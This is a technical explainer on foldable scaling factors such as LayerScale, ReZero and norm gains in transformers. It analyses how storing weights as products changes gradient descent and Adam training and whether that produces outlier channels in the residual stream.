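# Scaling factors that can be folded away but still shape training, such as LayerScale and ReZero under Adam

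## Background: channels, rotations and two ways of updating weights

Many neural networks contain learned scaling factors, which multiply a signal as it passes through the network and are trained along with the other weights. LayerScale, a technique from image recognition, has one factor for every coordinate of a layer's output, while ReZero has one for the whole layer. After training, an engineer can fold such a factor into the adjacent weight matrix by multiplying the two and deleting the factor, which leaves the network's outputs exactly the same. During training, however, the factors are separate numbers, and the optimizer (the rule that changes the weights after each batch of data) updates a weight stored as a product of two numbers differently from a weight stored as one number. The open question is whether this difference affects the finished network, and especially whether it influences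 which coordinates end up with unusually large values.

Such coordinates are a puzzle because, on paper, a transformer should have none.

### The residual stream

A transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one in a table called the embedding. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information from one token's vector to another's, while multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process each vector separately. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding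 turns it into a score for each possible next token.

A channel is one coordinate of the residual stream or of any other activation vector. The stream may have a few hundred channels in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

A layer reads the stream through a full matrix, which means that every number entering the layer is a weighted sum over all the channels. It writes its result back through another full matrix. Let $x_l$ stand for the stream before layer $l$, $I_l$ for the reading matrix, $O_l$ for the writing matrix and $f_l$ for whatever happens in between. Then

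$$x_{l+1} = x_l + O_l\, f_l(I_l x_l).$$

An attention layer has several reading matrices, and its $f_l$ mixes the vectors of different tokens, but nothing in what follows depends on that.

### Why no channel should stand out

For any rotation $R$ of the stream's coordinate space, $R^\top R$ is the identity matrix. We can use $R$ to build a second network from the first by multiplying every embedding vector by $R$ and replacing each reading matrix $I_l$ with $I_l R^\top$, each writing matrix $O_l$ with $R O_l$, and the unembedding $U$ with $U R^\top$.

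A token now enters the stream as $R x_0$ instead of $x_0$. The first layer reads $I_0 R^\top R x_0 = I_0 x_0$, the same input as before, so $f_0$ returns the same result and the layer writes $R O_0 f_0(I_0 x_0)$. Adding this to $R x_0$ gives $R x_1$. The same step repeats at every later layer, and the unembedding then cancels the rotation, because $U R^\top R x_L = U x_L$. All outputs are unchanged, although practically every number in the stream is different.

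Suppose a two-channel stream is (5, 0) and one row of a reading matrix is (2, 1), which gives a product of 10. Rotating both by 45 degrees changes the stream to (3.54, 3.54) and the row to (0.71, 2.12). The stream's signal was all in the first channel and is now split equally between the two, but the product is still 10, so later computations give the same results.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about word embeddings, using an arbitrary invertible matrix that is applied to the embedding and undone in the weights that follow. For transformers a rotation is safer, because most of them normalize the stream before each reading by dividing the vector by its overall size, which a rotation doesn't change. Two other parts of the usual normalization do depend on particular axes. LayerNorm first subtracts the average over all channels, and both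 LayerNorm and the simpler RMSNorm usually end by multiplying each channel by a learned number, the norm gain. The 2021 framework of Elhage and colleagues folds both steps into the next reading matrix, which leaves only the division. Elementwise activation functions such as ReLU act on each number separately, so they do single out the hidden neurons inside an MLP, but those neurons are not part of the residual stream.

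Rotated copies of a network compute the same function, but this does not determine which copy training will reach. The copies are equally likely only if neither the starting weights nor the optimizer favours any axis. Starting weights meet this condition if they are independent Gaussian draws of equal variance. A channel that stands out in a trained transformer therefore points to the training procedure or to the form in which the network stores its weights, because the set of functions the network can compute gives no channel an advantage.

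### Privileged bases and outlier channels

A privileged basis is a set of coordinate axes along which a trained network's activations or weights behave differently from random directions, which can be measured. The 2021 framework used the term more narrowly, for cases where the architecture itself encourages features (properties of the input that the network represents) to line up with the axes. Its table of variables therefore marks MLP activations as privileged and the residual stream as not, although the residual stream does have a privileged basis in the broader sense. *Toy Models of Superposition* stresses that features often fail to line up with the axes even where an activation function encourages it, so a privileged basis does not guarantee that each axis represents a feature.

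The residual stream has outlier channels, whose values are consistently far larger than those of the other channels. *BERT Busters* (2021) reported them in six language models of the BERT family and in four other transformers, including GPT-2. It looked for them in the weights. In BERT, they showed up as a LayerNorm gain and bias of unusual size at the same position in layer after layer. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) still uses only the weights. For each layer's attention matrices, it computes the length of the row or column that belongs to each channel and flags any length more than four standard deviations above the average. It counts a channel as persistent if it is an outlier in at least three layers.

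Other papers identify outliers from activations rather than weights. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, counted any value in the stream above 6 in absolute size as an outlier. They took this definition from Tim Dettmers, who had found coordinates up to 20 times larger than any other. In their own model of 200 million parameters, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 channels exceeded this threshold in a typical layer. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, report that the same channels are outliers whatever the input text, with the most extreme values at the first token. The choice between weights and activations matters for scaling factors because folding a norm gain into the next matrix changes the lengths of that matrix's columns, which can change a weight-based count, but leaves the values in the stream unchanged.

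### Kurtosis

A threshold such as 6 suits one model and not the next. Kurtosis, a standard statistic for heavy tails, needs no threshold. For one token's vector with $D$ channels and average value $\mu$, it is

$$\mathrm{Kurt}(x) = \frac{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d}(x_d-\mu)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d}(x_d-\mu)^2\right)^2}.$$

The fourth power makes the largest deviations dominate the sum, and the division removes the overall scale, so doubling the whole vector does not change the value. Researchers average this value over many tokens.

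In a stream of 1,000 channels where one channel is 1 and the other 999 are zero, the average squared deviation from the mean and the average fourth power of the deviation are both about 0.001. The kurtosis is therefore about 0.001 / 0.001², or 1,000 (more precisely, 998). Rotating the vector to a random direction preserves its length but lowers its kurtosis to about 3. The standard way to choose a random direction is to draw 1,000 independent Gaussian numbers and rescale the list to length 1, which makes a typical entry about 0.03. Rescaling doesn't change kurtosis, so the rotated vector has about the same kurtosis as a Gaussian, whose fourth moment is 3 when its variance is 1.

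The 2023 paper by Elhage and colleagues extends the argument to a real stream, which holds many features at once. If each feature lies along its own random direction, it contributes entries that look Gaussian, and a sum of independent Gaussians is also Gaussian. The expected kurtosis therefore stays at 3, and a value well above 3 is evidence of a privileged basis.

Kaul and colleagues calculate how one large channel affects the kurtosis of a vector that has Gaussian noise of unit variance in every channel and an extra amount $\alpha$ in one of them. With 1,000 channels, their formula gives a kurtosis of about 11 when $\alpha$ is 10, about 825 when it is 100, and 996 when it is 1,000. If $\alpha$ equals the number of channels, $D$, the kurtosis is $D - 4 + 12/D - 6/D^2$, so it grows almost linearly with the model's width. They consider this assumption conservative because the largest activation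 in their GPT-2 model with 768 channels was 7,018. That comparison is loose, since 7,018 is a raw activation and $\alpha$ is measured relative to the noise in the other channels. With $\alpha = D$, the formula gives a kurtosis of 764 for that model. The measured values, averaged over layers, were 515 at the first token and 142 at the rest.

A kurtosis of 3 does not prove that the axes are not privileged. If every feature had its own channel and took Gaussian values, the axes would be as privileged as possible, but the kurtosis would still be 3. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but consider it unlikely, because many features are probably sparse, meaning absent from most inputs.

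Some papers use the same word for a different quantity. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) first computes each channel's root mean square over many tokens, then takes the ratio of the fourth moment of these values across channels to their squared second moment, without subtracting the mean. This measure is 1 when all channels are equally large and $D$ when all but one are zero. A stream of plain Gaussian noise scores 3 on the per-token measure but close to 1 on this one.

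### Gradient descent and Adam

Training computes, for each weight $\theta$, the gradient $g_t$: how fast the loss (the network's error on the current batch) would rise if that weight grew. Gradient descent steps against it, with a learning rate $\eta$ that sets the pace:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\, g_t.$$

Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. If a reading matrix $I$ has gradient $G$, its rotated counterpart $I R^\top$ has gradient $G R^\top$, and one step takes it to $(I - \eta G) R^\top$, the rotated counterpart of the updated matrix. The same holds for writing matrices. Jackson (2023) explains in *An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* that two networks that differ only by a rotation, trained on the same data in the same order, therefore give the same outputs at every step. An optimizer with this property is called rotation-equivariant.

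Large language models almost never train this way. The usual choice is Adam or a close variant. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, keep two running averages for every single weight, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2.$$

Both start at zero and are therefore too small at first, so Adam corrects them and then divides one by the square root of the other:

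$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}.$$

The suggested defaults are $\eta = 0.001$, $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$. The constant $\epsilon$ keeps the denominator away from zero.

*A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) uses a constant gradient $b$ as a test case. The corrected averages then equal $b$ and $b^2$ from the first step on, so after the division the weight moves by $\eta\, b/(|b|+\epsilon)$. The size of this step is almost exactly $\eta$ whether $b$ is 1 or 0.01. It shrinks noticeably only when the gradient is about as small as $\epsilon$, and it is half of $\eta$ at $b = \epsilon = 10^{-8}$. Without the correction, the first step would be about three times too long, and the average of squares would need on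 the order of a thousand steps to settle.

A weight moves at nearly the full learning rate when its gradients agree from step to step, and more slowly when they keep changing sign, because $\hat m_t$ is then small beside $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$. The learning rate is thus roughly a ceiling on each weight's step. Multiplying all of a weight's gradients by the same number leaves its steps unchanged, apart from the effect of $\epsilon$. This matters for scaling factors because a factor in front of a weight also multiplies the weight's gradient. Adam is coordinatewise, meaning it rescales each weight's step by that weight's own gradient history, so it is not rotation-equivariant. For this reason, Elhage and colleagues suspected in their 2023 paper that Adam produces the outlier channels.

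Nearly every training run also uses weight decay, which multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each step, so that weights drift towards zero unless the gradient counteracts this. In *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) showed that under Adam this is not the same as adding a penalty on large weights to the loss. Adam would divide the penalty's gradient along with the rest of the gradient, so weights with large gradients would shrink less than others. Their version, AdamW, applies the shrinkage separately. In the common PyTorch implementation, the multiplier is $1 - \eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the decay coefficient (*Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, 2026). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as a typical $\lambda$ for language models, which at a learning rate of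 0.001 means a multiplier of 0.9999 per step.

Learning-rate warm-up gradually raises $\eta$ from near zero to its full value at the start of training. Kaul and colleagues used warm-ups of 1,000 to 10,000 steps, depending on the size of the model.

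## Which scaling factors can be folded away, and which of them distinguish channels

Adam treats every stored number separately, so the position of a scaling factor matters. Learned scaling factors usually sit in one of four places: on the whole output of a layer, on each channel of that output, on each channel of a normalized vector, or on the rows and columns of a weight matrix. These can all be folded away after training, but only some of them scale channels differently. Other factors have almost the same formula but cannot be folded away.

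### Four scaling factors

In ReZero, each layer has a single factor. Bachlechner, Majumder and colleagues (2020), in *ReZero is All You Need*, multiply everything the layer adds to the stream by one learned number $\alpha_l$:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \alpha_l\, F_l(x_l).$$

Here $F_l$ is the layer's whole computation, from reading matrix to writing matrix. Every $\alpha_l$ starts at 0, so an untrained network passes its input through unchanged. In the transformer version, an attention layer and the MLP after it share one $\alpha$. This version also removes LayerNorm and its gains.

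LayerScale has one factor per channel. Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2021), in *Going deeper with Image Transformers*, define it as

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \mathrm{diag}(\lambda_{l,1},\dots,\lambda_{l,d})\, F_l(N(x_l)),$$

where $N$ is a normalization and $\mathrm{diag}(\dots)$ is a matrix with the factors on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying by this matrix multiplies channel $i$ by $\lambda_{l,i}$. Attention layers and MLPs each have their own set. All the factors start at the same small value, which is 0.1 in networks up to 18 blocks deep (a block is one attention layer and one MLP), $10^{-5}$ at 24 blocks and $10^{-6}$ beyond that. The small start serves the same purpose as ReZero's zero. The reason for having a separate factor for each channel was a hoped-for effect on training: Touvron and colleagues wanted to "group the updates of the weights associated with the same output channel".

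The norm gain $g_i$ belongs to the normalization in front of a layer. In RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019) introduced in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, it follows the division by the vector's root mean square:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_{j} x_j^2}.$$

The gains start at 1. LayerNorm also adds a learned offset at the end.

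Row and column multipliers can go on any matrix. In the version that Velikanov, Chahed and colleagues (2026) propose in *Learnable Multipliers*, the network computes with

$$\overline{W}_{ij} = r_i\, W_{ij}\, c_j.$$

The optimizer updates the stored weight $W$ and the multipliers $r$ and $c$, and $\overline{W}$ is the effective weight. Each $r_i$ scales one output of the matrix and each $c_j$ scales one input. A simpler version uses a single multiplier $s$ for the whole matrix. The multipliers start at 1 or at values tuned beforehand.

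This last form covers the other three. A LayerScale factor is a row multiplier on the layer's writing matrix, and ReZero's $\alpha$ is the single number $s$. Velikanov and colleagues point out that a norm gain is a column multiplier on the matrix that follows the normalization.

### Folding on a two-by-two matrix

Suppose a layer's writing matrix and bias are

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = \begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

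For the input (1, 1), the layer computes (3, 7) + (1, −1) = (4, 6). LayerScale factors of 2 and 0.5 turn this into (8, 3). To fold them, we multiply each row of the matrix, and the bias entry that belongs to it, by that row's factor:

$$\overline{W} = \begin{pmatrix}2&4\\1.5&2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \overline{b} = \begin{pmatrix}2\\-0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The input (1, 1) now gives (6, 3.5) + (2, −0.5) = (8, 3) without a separate scaling factor. Leaving the bias unscaled would have given (7, 2.5), which is wrong. Folding works for any input, and Touvron and colleagues say this is why LayerScale leaves the network's expressive power unchanged. ReZero folds in the same way, except that one $\alpha$ multiplies every row and the whole bias.

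A norm gain acts before the matrix, so it folds forward into the columns. If the normalized vector is (1, 1) and the gains are 2 and 0.5, the matrix receives (2, 0.5) and returns (3, 8), leaving the bias aside. Multiplying the first column by 2 and the second by 0.5 gives

$$\overline{W} = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\6&2\end{pmatrix},$$

which returns (3, 8) for the plain vector (1, 1). Every matrix that reads the normalized vector needs the same change. In attention, these are the query, key and value matrices, which determine where a token looks and what it copies. In an MLP, they are the first matrix or matrices, and after the last layer it is the unembedding. LayerNorm's offset $\beta$ becomes an extra bias $W\beta$. One practical snag is that some models use the same table as embedding and unembedding. Folding the last gain then requires a separate copy of the table, because the embedding must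 stay as it was.

Row and column multipliers can be folded into a weight matrix together. If the matrix has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), then $r = (2, 0.5)$ and $c = (1, 3)$ give an effective matrix with rows (2, 12) and (1.5, 6). Velikanov and colleagues merge their multipliers this way before using a model, so the multipliers add no memory use or running time after training.

These examples suggest that a factor is foldable if, for every value it can take, the remaining weights can be set to produce the same outputs on every input without it. In practice, the factor must be the same for all inputs, and only linear operations may separate it from the matrix that absorbs it. The gains in AdaLN, a normalization often used in image generators built on diffusion transformers, fail the first condition. These generators produce a picture over many steps, and the gains change from step to step, so no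 fixed matrix can absorb them.

### Rotations separate ReZero from LayerScale

Some foldable factors scale every channel equally, while others distinguish channels by scaling them differently. Multiplying a vector by a single number and then rotating it gives the same result as rotating it first. With unequal factors, the order generally matters. For example, applying factors of 2 and 0.5 to (1, 0) and then rotating by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 1.41), but rotating first gives (1.41, 0.35). *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) writes this as $\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)Q \neq Q\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)$ for a general rotation $Q$, unless all entries of $\gamma$ are equal. The two sides are equal only if $Q$ does not mix channels that have different factors.

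In *KroQuant*, Bouquet, Khodamoradi and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters for normalizations. They rotated 32 random vectors with 64 channels, normalized them, rotated them back and compared the result with normalizing alone. The largest difference was 0.0000017 for RMSNorm, which is rounding error, and 4.4 for AdaRMSNorm, a variant that also gives each channel its own scale.

Some compression methods depend on this distinction. *SliceGPT*, by Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), rotates the stream and then deletes the least important directions, and *QuaRot* (2024) rotates it so that 4-bit numbers can represent it well. Both first fold the norm gains into the neighbouring matrices, because the rotation would otherwise change the outputs. LayerNorm's mean subtraction is a similar obstacle because it singles out the direction in which all channels are equal,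 as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains. *SliceGPT* folds this subtraction backward into the embedding and the matrices that write to the stream.

ReZero's factor $\alpha$ cannot by itself distinguish one channel from another. If we rotate the stream of a ReZero network, each writing matrix $O$ becomes $RO$, and since $\alpha RO = R\alpha O$, the result is again a ReZero network in which each layer keeps its $\alpha$. An outlier channel in such a network must have another source, such as Adam's separate steps for each matrix entry. The factor could still strengthen or weaken such an effect, because it scales the whole layer's contribution. Touvron and colleagues also tested a version of ReZero with LayerNorm put back so that training would converge. That version has norm gains, which are per-channel scalars, so it is not an example of a network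 without them.

LayerScale can distinguish channels, but its factors usually start equal. While they are equal, the diagonal matrix is a single number times the identity, which commutes with every rotation. Channels then become unequal only if training moves their factors apart. Touvron and colleagues also tried drawing each initial factor at random between zero and twice the usual value, which makes channels unequal before the first step.

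LayerScale does not restrict which functions the network can compute, even when its factors are unequal. Let $\Lambda$ be the diagonal matrix of factors and $O$ the stored writing matrix, so that the effective writing matrix is $\Lambda O$. A copy of the network rotated by $R$ needs the effective matrix $R\Lambda O$. If no factor is zero, the copy can keep the old factors and store $\Lambda^{-1}R\Lambda O$, whereas storing $RO$ would generally give the wrong effective matrix. The channel axes are therefore special only in how the network stores its weights. An optimizer works on those stored weights, so a foldable factor could still influence the outcome of training.

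A multiplier's position determines which channels it can distinguish. Each row multiplier on a matrix that writes to the residual stream corresponds to one channel of the stream, as does each column multiplier on a matrix that reads from it. Column multipliers on a writing matrix and row multipliers on a reading matrix correspond to hidden neurons or to coordinates inside an attention head, so they have no direct link to the stream's outlier channels.

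### Hard cases

Gemma-2, a language model from Google, normalizes each layer's output a second time and multiplies it by per-channel gains before adding it to the stream:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\, N(O_l z_l).$$

Here $N$ is RMSNorm without gains and $z_l$ is the vector that the writing matrix receives. This resembles LayerScale with one extra normalization, which makes folding impossible. $N$ always returns a vector whose root mean square is 1. Gains of 2 and 0.5 turn the normalized vector (1, 1) into (2, 0.5), whose root mean square is 1.46, so no choice of writing matrix could make $N$ return it. A single number in this position can't be folded backward either, because doubling the whole matrix doesn't change the normalized result, as Zhang and Sennrich show. Folding forward also fails, because the network immediately adds the vector to the stream.

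In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), reading Gemma-2's layer outputs before the normalization gave their contribution to the residual stream with a median relative error of 0.94. Reading them after it reduced the error to less than one part in ten million. Engineers can remove such a normalization only approximately, because it divides by a quantity that varies with the input. *Pangu Light* (2025) does so for the Pangu language models by replacing the division with a fixed factor that the preceding matrix can absorb.

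*A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* shows that gains in this position prevent the residual stream from rotating freely. The set of functions the network can compute therefore favours the channel axes. An outlier channel in Gemma-2 would be less surprising than one in an ordinary transformer, so it would be weak evidence about foldable factors.

A vector of factors placed before a normalization also can't be folded exactly into the norm's gain, because the factors change the number that RMSNorm divides by, and this number depends on the input. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls this PreAffine and computes $\mathrm{RMSNorm}(\lambda \odot x)$, where $\odot$ multiplies channel by channel. With $\lambda = (7, 1)$, the stream vector (1, 1) becomes (7, 1), whose root mean square is 5, so the result is (1.4, 0.2). An ordinary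 norm gain of (1.4, 0.2) would give the same result for this input. For the stream vector (1, 7), PreAffine returns (1, 1), while the ordinary gain returns (0.28, 0.28).

In one of their trained models, a channel had a PreAffine factor of 7.19 and an ordinary gain of only 0.06. That channel entered the division at more than seven times its value in the stream, but it reached the following matrix at less than half strength (7.19 × 0.06 = 0.43), relative to a channel with both factors at 1. A single gain could not produce both effects. The PreAffine factors could be folded backward, into the embedding and all the matrices that write to the stream, only if every normalization in the network used the same vector $\lambda$.

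Similar reasoning applies to ResScale, which Yu, Si and colleagues (2022) compare with LayerScale in *MetaFormer Baselines for Vision*. ResScale multiplies each channel of the stream itself by a factor, initially 1, before the layer adds its output. If a layer's factors all equaled the same positive number, we could fold them into the embedding and all earlier writing matrices, because the earlier normalizations would cancel the change. Unequal factors would change the vectors those normalizations return, so we could not fold them in this way.

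A factor of exactly zero can be folded, but folding it destroys information. If the LayerScale factor for the row (1, 2) is zero, the effective row is (0, 0), just as it would be for the row (300, −7). While the network stores the factor separately, training can raise it from zero and bring the row (1, 2) back into use, but folding erases that row. Every layer of a ReZero network starts with random stored weights and a factor of zero, so its effective weights are zero.

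If two foldable factors $a$ and $b$ appear only as the product $ab$, their separate values don't affect what the network computes, so 4 and 0.25 give the same network as 1 and 1. Velikanov and colleagues describe such a pair in attention, where the row multipliers of the query and key matrices always appear multiplied together. During training the product stayed stable while the ratio drifted. The drift would be harmless in exact arithmetic, but it produced very large activations and eventually made some runs fail. A small weight decay of 0.002 on the multipliers fixed the problem. Removing the redundant multipliers instead gave slightly worse models, even though it left the set of possible functions unchanged. A single factor has the same ambiguity with the matrix next to it, because a factor of 0.5 on the row (2, 4) is equivalent to a factor of 1 on the row (1, 2). A layer with a small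 LayerScale factor on a channel may therefore still write a lot to that channel.

### The argument in five premises

The case that foldable factors help determine which channels become special rests on five premises:

1. The factor is foldable, so a network without it can compute exactly the same functions.
2. Storing a weight as a factor times another weight changes the path that the effective weight takes during training.
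3. This change acts channel by channel, so it depends on the axes and not only on the overall size of a layer's output.
4. The change lasts until the end of training and leaves a privileged basis in the network.
5. Folding the factor away afterwards does not remove that basis.

Premise 1 can be checked with algebra. It holds for ReZero, LayerScale, norm gains, and row and column multipliers, but fails for Gemma-2's gains on normalized outputs and, in general, for PreAffine and ResScale. Premises 2 and 3 depend on the optimizer and can be derived from its update rule. Premise 3 fails for ReZero, which has only one factor for all the channels of a layer. Testing premise 4 requires training runs, because an early difference could fade later. The answer for premise 5 depends partly on whether one measures weights or activations in the residual stream, since folding changes only the weights.

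Even if all five premises are true, the scaling factors may not be the main cause of outlier channels, because Adam could produce such channels without any per-channel scalars.

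## How splitting a weight into two parts changes gradient descent

A foldable factor can affect the finished network only through the updates during training. Plain gradient descent is the simplest optimizer for studying this effect. When the weights are not split, it treats all directions alike, so any dependence on the channel axes must come from the split.

### One channel

Take one channel of the residual stream and one layer that writes to it. The layer stores a row of weights $w$ and a LayerScale factor $\lambda$, and the network computes with the effective row $v = \lambda w$. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $v$. By the chain rule, the factor's gradient is $w^\top g$ and the stored row's gradient is $\lambda g$. The algebra is simplest if the steps are infinitely small, a limit that theorists call gradient flow:

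$$\frac{d\lambda}{dt} = -w^\top g, \qquad \frac{dw}{dt} = -\lambda g.$$

The product rule then gives the motion of the effective row:

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = \frac{d\lambda}{dt}\,w + \lambda\,\frac{dw}{dt} = -\left(\lambda^2 I + w w^\top\right) g.$$

If the row were not split into $\lambda$ and $w$, gradient descent would move it along $-g$. *Get rich quick* (Kunin, Raventós and colleagues, 2024) studies this equation in a linear network with a single hidden neuron. The derivation needs only the chain rule, so it holds in any network where $\lambda$ and $w$ appear only as a product.

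Suppose $\lambda = 0.1$, $w = (1, 0)$ and $g = (1, 1)$. The unsplit row moves along $-(1, 1)$. For the split row, $\lambda^2 g$ is $(0.01, 0.01)$ and $(w^\top g)\,w$ is $(1, 0)$, so the row moves along the negative of their sum, $-(1.01, 0.01)$. The gradient is the same in both entries, but the split row moves 101 times as far in the entry where it already has weight.

The term $\lambda^2 I$ comes from the stored row, and $ww^\top$ comes from the factor. Because the factor multiplies the entire row, changing it can only lengthen or shorten the row in its current direction. The term $ww^\top$ therefore groups the updates, as Touvron and colleagues hoped. If the factor were frozen at 0.1, this term would vanish and the row would follow $-0.01\,g$, which is ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate 100 times smaller. Changing the learning rate can't reproduce the effect of a trained factor,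 because a trained factor speeds up one direction and not the others.

Premise 2, that the split changes the path of the effective weight, is therefore true under gradient descent. The size of the change depends on the starting values. A LayerScale factor of $10^{-6}$ on a row of length 1 makes movement along the row about a trillion times as fast as movement across it. A norm gain usually has a milder effect. If the gain starts at 1 and feeds query, key and value matrices whose columns all have length 1, then $w$ is the three columns it scales, joined together, and $\|w\|^2 = 3$. The speed is then 4 along $w$ and 1 across it.

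### A quantity that training cannot change

The two equations for $\lambda$ and $w$ also give

$$\frac{d}{dt}\lambda^2 = -2\lambda\, w^\top g = \frac{d}{dt}\|w\|^2,$$

so the difference $\delta = \lambda^2 - \|w\|^2$ stays constant throughout training, whatever the data. In the example it is 0.01 − 1 = −0.99. A LayerScale row that starts with $\lambda = 10^{-6}$ and $\|w\| = 1$ has $\delta \approx -1$. If its factor later grows to 0.5, $\|w\|^2$ must have grown to 1.25. By then the speed is 1.5 along the row and 0.25 across it, a ratio of 6 instead of a trillion.

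Kunin and colleagues use this constant to describe the motion without mentioning the two parts separately:

$$\lambda^2 I + ww^\top = \frac{\kappa+\delta}{2}\,I + \frac{\kappa-\delta}{2}\,\frac{vv^\top}{\|v\|^2}, \qquad \kappa = \sqrt{\delta^2 + 4\|v\|^2}.$$

With $\delta = -0.99$ and $\|v\| = 0.1$, $\kappa$ is 1.01 and the two coefficients are 0.01 and 1, as before. Two networks with the same effective weights but different values of $\delta$ therefore train differently, even though their outputs are identical at the start.

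When $\delta$ is large and positive, the first term dominates and the row trains almost as if it had not been split. When $\delta$ is far below zero, the row first changes length along its initial direction, then turns slowly towards the direction that fits the data. LayerScale's small factors make $\delta$ negative. The size of the delay depends on $|\delta|$ relative to the length the row eventually needs.

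### Rotating two channels by 45 degrees

Premise 3 requires the change to depend on the channel axes. We can test this with just two channels and a single input. Each channel has one stored weight, and the speed of channel $i$ is $\lambda_i^2 + w_i^2$. Let both factors $\lambda_i$ be 0.1, the stored weights (1, 0) and the gradient (1, 1). The first channel moves at speed 1.01 and the second at 0.01, so the step is $-(1.01, 0.01)$ per unit of learning rate. The numbers are the same as before, but the two entries now belong to two channels instead of two inputs of one channel.

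Rotating the channels by 45 degrees turns the effective weights (0.1, 0) into (0.0707, 0.0707) and the gradient (1, 1) into (0, 1.414). With the factors still at 0.1, the stored weights are (0.707, 0.707). The first channel has zero gradient, so it doesn't move. The second has speed 0.01 + 0.5 = 0.51, and 0.51 × 1.414 = 0.721, so the step is $-(0, 0.721)$. If training respected the rotation, the step would be the original one rotated by 45 degrees, which is $-(0.707, 0.721)$.

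When both channels share one factor, as in ReZero, the factor's gradient is the sum over channels, $w^\top g$. This sum is 1 both before the rotation (1 × 1 + 0 × 1) and after it (0.707 × 0 + 0.707 × 1.414). The step after the rotation is $-(0.01 \times (0, 1.414) + (0.707, 0.707)) = -(0.707, 0.721)$, which is exactly the original step rotated.

| How the network stores the weights | Step before rotation | That step, rotated | Step the rotated network takes |
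|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | −(1, 1) | −(0, 1.414) | −(0, 1.414) |
| One factor per channel | −(1.01, 0.01) | −(0.707, 0.721) | −(0, 0.721) |
| One shared factor | −(1.01, 0.01) | −(0.707, 0.721) | −(0.707, 0.721) |

The result for the shared factor holds for any rotation $R$, because $(Rw)^\top(Rg) = w^\top g$. It also holds for whole matrices, where the factor's gradient is the sum of the entrywise products of the stored matrix and the gradient. Premise 3 therefore holds for LayerScale and fails for ReZero, even without Adam.

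The fair comparison keeps the factors at 0.1 after the rotation, because a new LayerScale network has equal factors and random Gaussian stored weights, which makes the rotated start exactly as likely as the original. Although the starting point favours no axis, the first update does. The factors' gradients are (1, 0) before the rotation and (0, 1) after it, so in each case the update changes only one factor, and the two are no longer equal.

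### Fewer coordinates, fewer groups

Breaking the symmetry doesn't by itself make any channel large. The best evidence on the split's effects comes from linear models. With one input per channel, the model is a diagonal linear network, in which each effective weight is a product of two numbers, $u_i v_i$. If the two numbers start equal, they stay equal in size, and the weight moves at a speed proportional to its magnitude. Under the same gradient, a weight of 0.01 moves 100 times more slowly than a weight of 1. Weights that grow early can then fit the data before the others have moved far from zero.

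Matt and Stöger (2025), in *Linear regression with overparameterized linear neural networks*, make this precise for regression problems with more unknowns than data points, where infinitely many solutions fit perfectly. Gradient flow on whole weights ends at the solution nearest to the start. As the starting scale $a$ shrinks, gradient flow on a diagonal network approaches the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values, which typically has many zeros. With two factors per weight, the remaining error shrinks like $a^{1-\varrho}$, where $\varrho$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the data. With three or more factors, it shrinks like $a$. If $\varrho$ is 0.9, a start 1,000 times smaller only halves the error with two factors, and in their experiments with noisy data $\varrho$ was very close to 1. A scaling factor times a stored weight is a two-factor product, so the slower rate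 applies to it.

Other papers compare the split directly with rotation-invariant training. *A case where a spindly two-layer linear network whips any neural network* (2020) notes that gradient descent is rotation invariant for any network with a fully connected input layer and a rotation-invariant initialization. It proves that such training learns certain sparse targets poorly, a limit that does not apply to a diagonal network. *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024) extends these results to noisy problems with at least as many examples as inputs.

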